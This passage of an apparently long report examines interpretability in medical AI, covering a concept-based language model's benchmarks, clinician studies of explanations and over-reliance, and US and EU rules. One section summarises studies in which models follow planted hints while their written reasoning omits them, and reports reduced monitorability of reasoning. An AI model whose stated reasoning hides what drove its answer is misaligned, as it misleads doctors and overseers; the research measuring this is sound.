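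| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 65.4% | 60.0% |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling scores within about 10 per cent of the other models on average and ahead of models with comparable budgets. In making the second claim, they overlook LLaDA, which writes by filling in blanks, like Steerling, and had about the same budget as Llama 2. LLaDA scored ten points higher than Steerling, and almost 20 points higher on MMLU.

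Interpretability does not account for all of that gap. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling's early weakness in knowledge to a poor training schedule that hid too many words at once. After they changed the schedule and added more training, its MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent. The other models also learned from different data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the concepts.

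Some evidence suggests that the concepts matter to the model's output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of an earlier version, reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several tests. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. A hospital might suppress a topic to keep it out of a patient leaflet, but it would still need to check the text for accuracy.

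### Asking the model for its reasons

A hospital could avoid these drawbacks by asking an ordinary language model to explain its answers. Many models already write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, and it often resembles a doctor's notes.

The written reasoning does affect the answer, because the model takes it in along with the question when it produces the answer. But the network also has direct access to the question and can use information that it never mentions. It might also favour an answer from the start and write reasoning that fits. Researchers test for this by planting a hint:

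1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the written reasoning in those cases admits to using the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting and a claim that the automatic grader expects a certain letter. According to the paper, these hints are worded more explicitly than those in earlier work, which may make models both follow and mention them more often. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

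In an influential early test by Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now out of date, but newer results on medical questions are no more reassuring. These are the figures from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* for hints that pointed to a wrong answer:

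| Model | Gave the hinted answer | Changed its original answer to the hinted one | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 77% | 69 | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 74% | 72% | 65 | Almost never |
| Gemini | 85% | 82% | 74 | Almost never |

When the hint was correct, all three models were right 99 to 100 per cent of the time. A hospital that tested them on records containing the correct diagnosis could therefore greatly overestimate their ability.

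Medical records contain many accidental hints. A referral letter might say "probable migraine", and a model could adopt that diagnosis but explain it entirely in terms of the patient's symptoms. Following the letter might be reasonable, since the referring doctor had seen the patient. But an explanation that leaves out the letter would mislead the doctor using the model into thinking that two independent assessments agreed, when the model had only repeated the referring doctor's.

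The doctor can check for this without looking inside the network, by removing the earlier diagnosis and asking the model again. This is the same kind of test as mirroring a mammogram or switching the asthma entry in a patient's record. But it works only for influences that somebody thinks to check, and a long record may contain dozens.

#### Whether leaving out the hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

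*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. This is plausible, because a partial explanation can still be true. A model might use the hint to decide which diagnosis to consider first and then give reasons that really did affect its answer. The paper's experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge and science questions, so they can't show how often leading models do this in medicine.

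The omission still matters to a doctor, even if every stated reason is accurate. If the model would have given a different diagnosis without the referral letter, the letter's influence is the most important thing for the doctor to know about the answer.

Mentioning the hint does not prove faithfulness either. A model might repeat a hint in passing and ignore it, so this paper used another language model to judge the reasoning instead of searching for keywords. A model could also report using a planted hint and still leave out other influences, such as the patient's race.

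Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability of the model's written reasoning.

### From eight billion parameters to the frontier

Steerling is small even compared with the models that prompted the original claim of futility. GPT-3, from 2020, is about 22 times as large. Developers of today's leading models rarely publish their models' sizes, but they use far more computation to train them than was used for Steerling.

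Whether the design would work at that scale depends on how the penalty for using it grows with model size. Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the concept layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. If this holds, the penalty for transparency would be relatively small in the largest models.

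The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The concept layer made up about 89 per cent of the smallest models, which had around 10 million parameters, so those models did unusually badly. It makes up only 4 per cent of Steerling. Concept models therefore seem to improve faster than ordinary ones as they grow partly because the smallest ones start at such a disadvantage, a bias that Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The trend shows that this disadvantage shrinks with size, but it can't rule out a new one that appears only in very capable models, for instance if they use ideas that no list of concepts covers.

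Steerling did slightly worse than forecast from the small models. Its error in predicting text was 2.72, compared with a forecast of 2.61, and 87.6 per cent of its output passed through concepts, compared with a forecast of 91.5 per cent. The results are fairly close to the forecasts for such a long extrapolation, but they are the only check on the trend at this size, and predicting the results for a frontier model would require another long extrapolation.

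A direct test would be to train two much larger models on the same data, one with a concept layer and one without, and compare them on clinical cases. Researchers could also plant hints in the cases and check whether the readable model's list of influential words includes the hints that written reasoning leaves out. Until such tests are done, the claim that built-in interpretability is unreachable remains plausible for open clinical questions. The best readable language model scores about the same on MMLU as Llama 2, which came out in 2023, so a hospital that wants the most accurate answers has to use a black box.

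## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors

A hospital that adopts a black-box model must decide whether to show doctors an explanation with each output. The usual argument for explanations is that doctors who see the reasons behind a prediction will know when to ignore it. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians the same advice, some of it wrong, with and without explanations. If explanations make no difference, that supports the claim that transparency is pointless, at least for decisions about individual patients.

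### Biased advice on respiratory failure

Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest of these experiments in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

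The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0 per cent. They then assessed six cases with a model's estimates, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on.

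With the accurate model, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps therefore recovered only about 2.3 points of the loss. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

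For patients over 80, the heat maps could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bone, connect low bone density with age, and conclude that the model was actually estimating the patient's age. A readable model would have made the error easier to spot, because its terms could include "aged 80 or over" with a large contribution to the pneumonia score, though clinicians might still have overlooked that term.

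### Seeing the formula behind a price

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model calculates its predictions. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices using a model's predictions. The model was a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

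The experiment used apartments chosen so that, with one exception, every version of the model gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in people's estimates therefore had to come from the display.

People who saw a formula with two features were better at guessing what the model would predict than people who saw a black box with eight, so they understood it better. But they followed its good predictions no more closely.

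The formula also revealed a weakness in the model, which in the first experiment added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the second and third bathrooms added $700,000. Yet participants who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who did not, as they did in a second experiment with lower prices. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who saw the formula also made worse estimates.

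Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people who were reading the formula from noticing that the apartment was odd. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the displays almost disappeared.

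These results are evidence against relying on built-in interpretability as a safeguard during a decision. The formula was complete and faithful, but people who saw it were less able to catch a large error. It is uncertain how far this applies to medicine, because the participants were online workers with no expertise in property. Doctors are much surer that asthma is dangerous than most people are of how much a third bathroom adds to the price of a home.

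The apartment experiments also tested only one way of using a readable model, in which every user had to find its faults while making a decision. One careful reader can sometimes find such faults in advance. In the pneumonia project, researchers found the asthma rule by inspecting the model before anyone used it on patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar discovery about a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. If the pattern of visits changed, the predictions could become wrong.

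### Persuasive explanations of skin disease

A good explanation should make people more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the two effects separately. They asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them.

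All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw one of three explanations: a heat map made with GradCAM, a common saliency method; similar images with the same diagnosis; or a written explanation by GPT-4V, the model that captioned skin images for KnoBo.

With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With written explanations, it rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

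Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. People still did better overall with the explanations because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the gain and loss would cancel out when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy. That gives about 58 per cent, below which the explanations would make people do worse overall.

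The written explanations were strongly post hoc, since GPT-4V was justifying another network's diagnosis. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. To a layperson, this sounded like a reason to believe the diagnosis.

#### How well doctors resisted wrong advice

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Their first choice was right 11.5 per cent of the time without AI and about 33 per cent with it. Wrong advice had little effect on them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors are resilient to an AI's errors.

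This conclusion is weaker than it seems, because doctors who were right only 11.5 per cent of the time could not have become much less accurate. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians' accuracy started at 73 per cent, and biased advice lowered it considerably.

Xu and colleagues also found that medical students deferred to the AI more than doctors did on the same task, which gives the conclusion some support. But they counted anyone who was right only when the AI was right as deferential. A student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then gave a different wrong one would also count.

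HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), an article on the published version, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, doctors gained 8.1 points less with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the interval for this difference ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so the explanations may have made no difference. One apparent benefit of the explanations was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

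Final accuracy was about the same whether people saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. But seeing it first increased the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right. Among doctors who received written explanations, the increase was 19 percentage points. Like the apartment experiments, this is a reason to have people commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

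The form of a written explanation may matter too. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats of language-model explanation and found that physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, though more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may help even if it misdescribes the model's calculation, because it gives a physician specific claims to check against the scan.

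### Rejecting advice that was right

Clinicians can harm patients by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) as well as by following wrong advice (over-reliance), though safety discussions usually focus on over-reliance. The AI in the doctors' skin experiment was right about 79 per cent of the time, so doctors who copied it would have done far better than the 33 per cent they achieved.

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, studied both problems in 125 clinicians who looked for bleeding in head CT scans. Fifty were radiologists and 75 were less experienced, according to Yesil (2026), *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, which summarises the version of the study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Each clinician read the same 50 scans three times: without AI, with a prediction,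 and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80 per cent of cases.

Clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice, and the annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice. The difference in accuracy may partly reflect how often the AI was right. With 40 correct and 10 incorrect predictions, clinicians who rejected a hypothetical 15 per cent of the correct ones and accepted a hypothetical 50 per cent of the incorrect ones would make six errors by rejecting and five by accepting. A less accurate AI would give clinicians more incorrect advice to accept.

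Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A clinician who diagnosed 80 of 100 scans correctly without help would diagnose about 88 correctly with this advice. The comparison is with no AI at all, so the gain includes the benefit of the prediction as well as the annotations.

Experiments that separate the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation often find that most of the benefit comes from the prediction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant. The test was among the better studies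 in the review, which rated only eight (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants caught 10 per cent of infections with a standard clinical rule and about 60 per cent with AI advice. They did about equally well whether the advice came with each symptom's contribution, similar cases, or only figures on the model's performance. The advice clearly helped, but the explanations seem not to have helped participants catch more infections, so the title is more optimistic than the results justify.

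The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI, except where it describes the effect in words. In each pair of numbers, the first is for advice alone and the second for advice with an explanation.

| Study and task | Participants | Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, respiratory failure | 457 hospital clinicians | Heat map | +2.9, +4.4 | −11.3, −9.1 | – |
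| Xu and colleagues, melanoma or mole | 623 lay people | Heat map | +8.6, +9.5 | −14.6, −15.3 | +4.8, +5.5 |
| Same | Same | Similar images | +8.6, +10.9 | −14.6, −17.0 | +4.8, +6.3 |
| Same | Same | Written | +8.6, +13.4 | −14.6, −21.1 | +4.8, +7.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, naming skin diseases | 153 primary care physicians | Written | – | Little change | +25.8, +17.7 |
| Gaube and colleagues, bleeding in the brain | 125 clinicians | Annotated scan | Fewer rejected correct advice | – | – |
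| Neurosurgeons' test, brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | Saliency map | – | – | +5.2, +6.0 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, apartment prices | 3,800 lay people in four experiments | Visible formula | No closer to good predictions | Closer to bad predictions in the first two experiments | – |

Only the heat maps in the respiratory failure experiment helped both when the model was right and when it was wrong, and both gains were small. For lay people judging moles, every kind of explanation made correct advice more useful and wrong advice more harmful. We would expect this if the explanations persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad.

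### Explanation methods that disagree

Explanations may fail to help clinicians catch a model's errors partly because two post hoc methods can highlight different parts of the same image for the same prediction, and a doctor has no obvious way to choose between them.

Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises a comparison published in the journal *Diagnostics*. The researchers applied LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and GradCAM++, a later version of GradCAM, to three networks that detect cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue. They scored the explanations in two ways:

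- Agreement with pathologists is the area that both the method and the pathologist marked, divided by the area that either marked. If each marks 100 pixels and 68 of these are the same, the score is 68 / 132, or about 0.52.
- Faithfulness is how much the network's output changes when the researchers disturb the areas that the method ranks as most important. If those areas really mattered, the output should change quickly.

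GradCAM++ agreed best with pathologists, with an average score of 0.52, while SHAP was the most faithful. Four methods and one collection of images are too little evidence for Yesil Science's conclusion that one tool cannot have both qualities.

The result still matters for catching errors, because agreement with experts is a poor way to choose explanations meant to reveal them. If a network called a healthy lymph node cancerous because of a speck of dust on the slide, a faithful map would reveal the mistake by highlighting the dust, which a pathologist would not mark. A hospital that chose its method by how well the maps matched pathologists' markings could end up with one that highlighted plausible tissue instead. The study did not test whether pathologists made better decisions with any of the methods.

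### The "false hope" critique and its replies

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made an influential case against relying on such explanations in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). One of their main arguments, as *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, is that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for deciding whether to believe it about one patient, because a doctor usually cannot tell whether an explanation of a single output is sensible and has to rely on intuition.

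A doctor who sees a heat map over a kidney assumes that the network recognised the kidney, and so credits the network with the doctor's own medical reasoning. The network may have responded to something else in the same place.

This wishful reading makes unfaithful explanations more dangerous. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reviews evidence supporting the critics before answering them. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation methods can produce reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. Eiband and colleagues found that explanations containing no information about a recommendation could earn about as much trust as real ones. Ghassemi and colleagues add that even a perfect account of how a model reached its output would not show that the output is true.

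Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors already rely on colleagues' explanations, which can be biased and often do not match how the colleagues reached their judgements. The comparison weakens the claim that an explanation must reproduce the reasoning exactly. It is less reassuring about safety, because a doctor can question a colleague and usually has some idea of what mistakes a trained person makes. A network can make mistakes that no colleague would, such as diagnosing pneumonia from bone density.

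Their better argument rests on an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, who found that radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with a black box's predictions alone. The radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This refutes the general claim that post hoc explanations cannot help with individual patients.

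The difference between this result and Jabbour and colleagues' may come from the task. When a map marks a suspected lesion, the radiologist can look there and check whether one is present. Gaube and colleagues' annotations may have helped for the same reason. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can affect large areas of the chest, so a highlighted region is harder to confirm or reject. In a photograph of a mole, the mole is already easy to see, and the heat maps helped very little. None of the experiments was designed to test this explanation, and the neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from saliency maps.

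Cinà and colleagues argue instead that the critique applies mainly to images, because entries in a patient's record, unlike pixels, are meaningful by themselves. If an explanation singles out body mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons. This argument is reasonable but only partly solves the problem. A SHAP chart can hide how two variables interact, and in the strep throat experiment, explanations that listed each symptom's contribution produced no visible gain.

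They also answer the argument that hospitals should simply test whether a tool works, as they do with drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. They point out that trials and explanations are compatible, and that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept much of this, since this use of explanations concerns a model's general behaviour rather than a decision about one patient.

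Some proposed remedies change when doctors see the advice. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement first. The apartment and skin experiments give some support to recording a judgement first, and a hospital could adopt this practice with any model, whether or not it is interpretable.

### Comparing readable models with post hoc explanations

None of these clinical experiments compares a readable model with a post hoc explanation of a black box. Perhaps the closest is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, in which Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a prototype-based model that estimates fetal age from ultrasound images. Such models calculate their output from an image's similarity to stored examples, so the examples shown to clinicians are part of the calculation.

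*Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026), an article by the company Paicon, describes what appears to be the same study. Predictions alone reduced clinicians' errors, and adding explanations reduced them slightly more, but the extra improvement was not statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with explanations. The explanations also made clinicians more confident without significantly changing how much they relied on the model. The study compared built-in explanations with no explanations, so it did not test whether a heat map would have done as well.

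A direct comparison could use patient records and work as follows:

1. Researchers train an additive model and a neural network on the same records. They leave in a known fault, such as the asthma pattern, so that both models underestimate the risk of the same patients.
2. They select patients for whom the two models give nearly the same estimate. Most of the estimates should be good, but some should be wrong because of the fault.
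3. They randomly assign clinicians to see the estimate alone, the estimate with the additive model's terms, or the estimate with a SHAP chart for the network. A fourth group sees a SHAP chart with the bars shuffled among the variables.
4. Clinicians record their own estimate and then revise it after seeing the model's.
5. The researchers measure how often clinicians accept good estimates and reject bad ones.

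The trial needs two models because a SHAP chart for a purely additive model would contain essentially the same numbers as the model's own terms. The shuffled charts act as a placebo. If they influenced decisions as much as real ones, clinicians would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind, in which doctors unknowingly received shuffled explanations in ten cases.

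Half of each group could also spend an hour studying the model beforehand, using the additive model's graphs or a summary of the network's SHAP values. This would test whether a readable model is more useful when clinicians study it in advance than when they use it during a decision.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that clinicians reject 40 per cent of bad estimates without an explanation and that a good explanation would raise this to 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference between two groups, researchers would need about 385 decisions on bad estimates in each group. If every clinician saw four bad estimates, each group would need 97 clinicians, or roughly 150 after a moderate allowance for the similarity of one person's decisions. The four groups would then need about 600 clinicians in total, compared with the 457 in Jabbour and colleagues'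 experiment. Measuring the effect of studying the model in advance would require more than 600.

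## What the law asks of explanations in medical AI

The law can require a company to explain its model whether or not explanations help clinicians. It could require a model that people can read, an explanation of each output, or only information about the system, such as its purpose and test results. Only the first requirement would rule out black boxes, since post hoc methods can explain a black box's individual outputs and any company can publish test results. None of the main American or European rules requires a readable model, though some come close to requiring an explanation of each output.

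### The independent-review test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns of repeated measurements.
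2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional rather than to a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software.

Many of the models described so far don't qualify for the exemption, however readable they are, because it excludes software that analyses images, signals or patterns. Mirai, AsymMirai and KnoBo analyse images, and FlowXAI analyses signals from a laboratory instrument. Goodfire's eleven measurements come from sequenced DNA, and the FDA counts genetic sequences as patterns. The exemption is therefore mainly open to models that work from patient records and to language models that read written notes.

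The guidance is the FDA's nonbinding interpretation of the statute. The current version dates from 29 January 2026, and the FDA still listed it as final in September. It replaced a version from three weeks earlier that contained a stray passage, noted in National Law Review, treating time-critical software as failing the criterion about recommendations. The FDA deleted the passage, but this changed little in practice because urgency still counts under the independent-review criterion.

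Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, includes the FDA's advice on meeting the independent-review criterion. The FDA recommends that companies provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter;
- a plain-language account of how the company developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and results;
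- relevant facts about the patient with each recommendation, including any missing or unexpected values.

Most of this information is about the system. The FDA comes closer to asking for an explanation of each output when it adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to their patient. But it does not ask for a readable model. It lists machine learning among the approaches a company might summarise, and it makes the same recommendations however complex the software is.

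In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report, and suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails because the company does not properly disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and test data, and provides no information about the key variables behind each recommendation. The company could fix the last problem with an additive model's terms or with a SHAP chart for a black box. The guidance sets no test of whether the chart accurately reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

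That omission matters because software that passes is not a device, so the FDA does not review it before hospitals use it. The doctor's review takes the place of the regulator's, and it may be a poor substitute. In the respiratory failure experiment, showing clinicians heat maps did not prevent most of the accuracy loss caused by biased advice. The FDA acknowledges that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, warns companies against information overload, and says that some may need to test their software with users. But the criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable and does not measure how often doctors catch its mistakes.

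A readable formula does not exempt software from the FDA's device rules when a decision is urgent, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review it. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It treats the same software as a device if the prediction is for an event within the next 24 hours, even though both versions could be simple points scores that a doctor can add up by hand.

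The cardiovascular example comes from a part of the 2026 guidance that relaxes the FDA's stance on software offering a single recommendation. The law firm Covington does not consider the revision a fundamental shift toward deregulation (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

### What the FDA accepts from a black box

Software that fails the test usually needs FDA authorisation, which a black box can obtain. Clairity Breast, which is similar to Mirai, estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. The FDA authorised it in 2025 through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. In its letter, the FDA calls the device Allix5 (apparently the same product) and places it in Class II, the middle of three risk classes.

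The output is a percentage. Innolitics' *DEN240047* (2025) dates the authorisation to 30 May and states that the device is not meant to detect cancer, recommend care or serve as the only basis for a decision. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* adds that the software works separately from the radiologist's reading and that patients can receive the result. The company told Diagnostic Imaging that it had validated the software on more than 77,000 mammograms from several hospitals and free-standing clinics.

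The authorisation suggests that the FDA will accept a model whose calculation nobody can read, given evidence of its performance and limits on its use. AsymMirai would need authorisation too. Its red box might help a radiologist spot a badly positioned breast, but its developers would still have to show that its estimates were accurate.

In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, so a manufacturer can follow them even if nobody can describe the device's logic. They focus on whether the right people receive useful information at the right time.

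### Model cards in health records

Another federal rule, known as HTI-1, covers the software that hospitals use for patient records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and the 2024 rule required its developers to document the predictive tools they supplied. This "model card" included a tool's purpose, training data and test performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers also had to publish information about how they managed risks and let selected users revise the documentation. These requirements concerned the system, and developers did not have to explain why a tool had flagged a particular patient.

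ONC has now withdrawn these requirements. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the new rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. After many objections it removed only 14, but it still dropped the model card.

One of ONC's reasons was that developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information. If so, the model card did little for decisions about individual patients. But the developers also had to pay for it, and busy doctors were probably not its most important readers, since a hospital's technical staff could have used it to compare products before buying one.

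TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other commenters objected that hospitals would now have to vet AI tools themselves. It adds that ONC may return to the subject in its next rule. Until then, Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their contracts, because much of what certification used to guarantee will now have to come from the market.

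### The European AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most diagnostic software is high-risk. The Act also lists specific uses that make a system high-risk, including emergency patient triage.

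The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The later date could matter much less for medicine, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices.

Article 13 requires companies to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe any features that help explain an output. Under Article 14, companies must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

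It is unclear how much explanation this requires, and no court has yet had to decide. To "interpret" an estimated risk of 17 per cent could mean knowing that about 17 in 100 similar patients have the condition, or knowing why this patient received that figure. The words "where applicable" suggest that lawmakers expected some systems to have no features for explaining individual outputs, so a black box with good instructions could probably comply.

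Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the organisation that made it, such as a hospital, of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses on the Act's separate list, so it does not apply to most medical devices. The explanation concerns the decision rather than the model's calculation, so a hospital might be able to give one without knowing how the network produced its score.

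#### The Court of Justice on "the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk.

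The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

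A readable model does not automatically meet this standard. If a hospital gave a patient all 56 terms of the pneumonia model, it would disclose the whole calculation without explaining much. A black box could meet the standard with a counterfactual, such as the earlier one about the 72-year-old woman's oxygen saturation. But the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the model did.

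The ruling has limited reach in medicine because a doctor usually makes the final decision. However, in an earlier case about a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on the score. A hospital that assigned places on a waiting list almost entirely by a risk score might therefore owe its patients an explanation.

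### A sepsis alert under both systems

Suppose a company sells a program that reads temperature, pulse and laboratory results from patients' records and sounds an alarm when the estimated risk of sepsis passes a threshold. The FDA uses almost this example in its guidance and classes the program as a device because its output is specific and time-critical. The program would still be a device if the company replaced a neural network with a three-line decision tree. In the EU, it would need independent assessment as a medical device and would therefore be high-risk.

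| What the company discloses | United States | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Required in the labelling | Required in the instructions |
| Risks and precautions | Required in the labelling | Required in the instructions |
| Accuracy | Evidence to the FDA; the 2024 principles recommend telling users | Required in the instructions, with results for particular groups where appropriate |
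| Data the alert needs | No general AI rule, but the FDA can require it for a particular device | Required where appropriate |
| How staff can oversee and override it | No general AI rule | Required in the instructions |
| How the model works | The 2024 principles recommend it "when available" | General logic required in the technical documentation for regulators |
| Reasons for each alert | No general requirement | Information on explanation features, where applicable |

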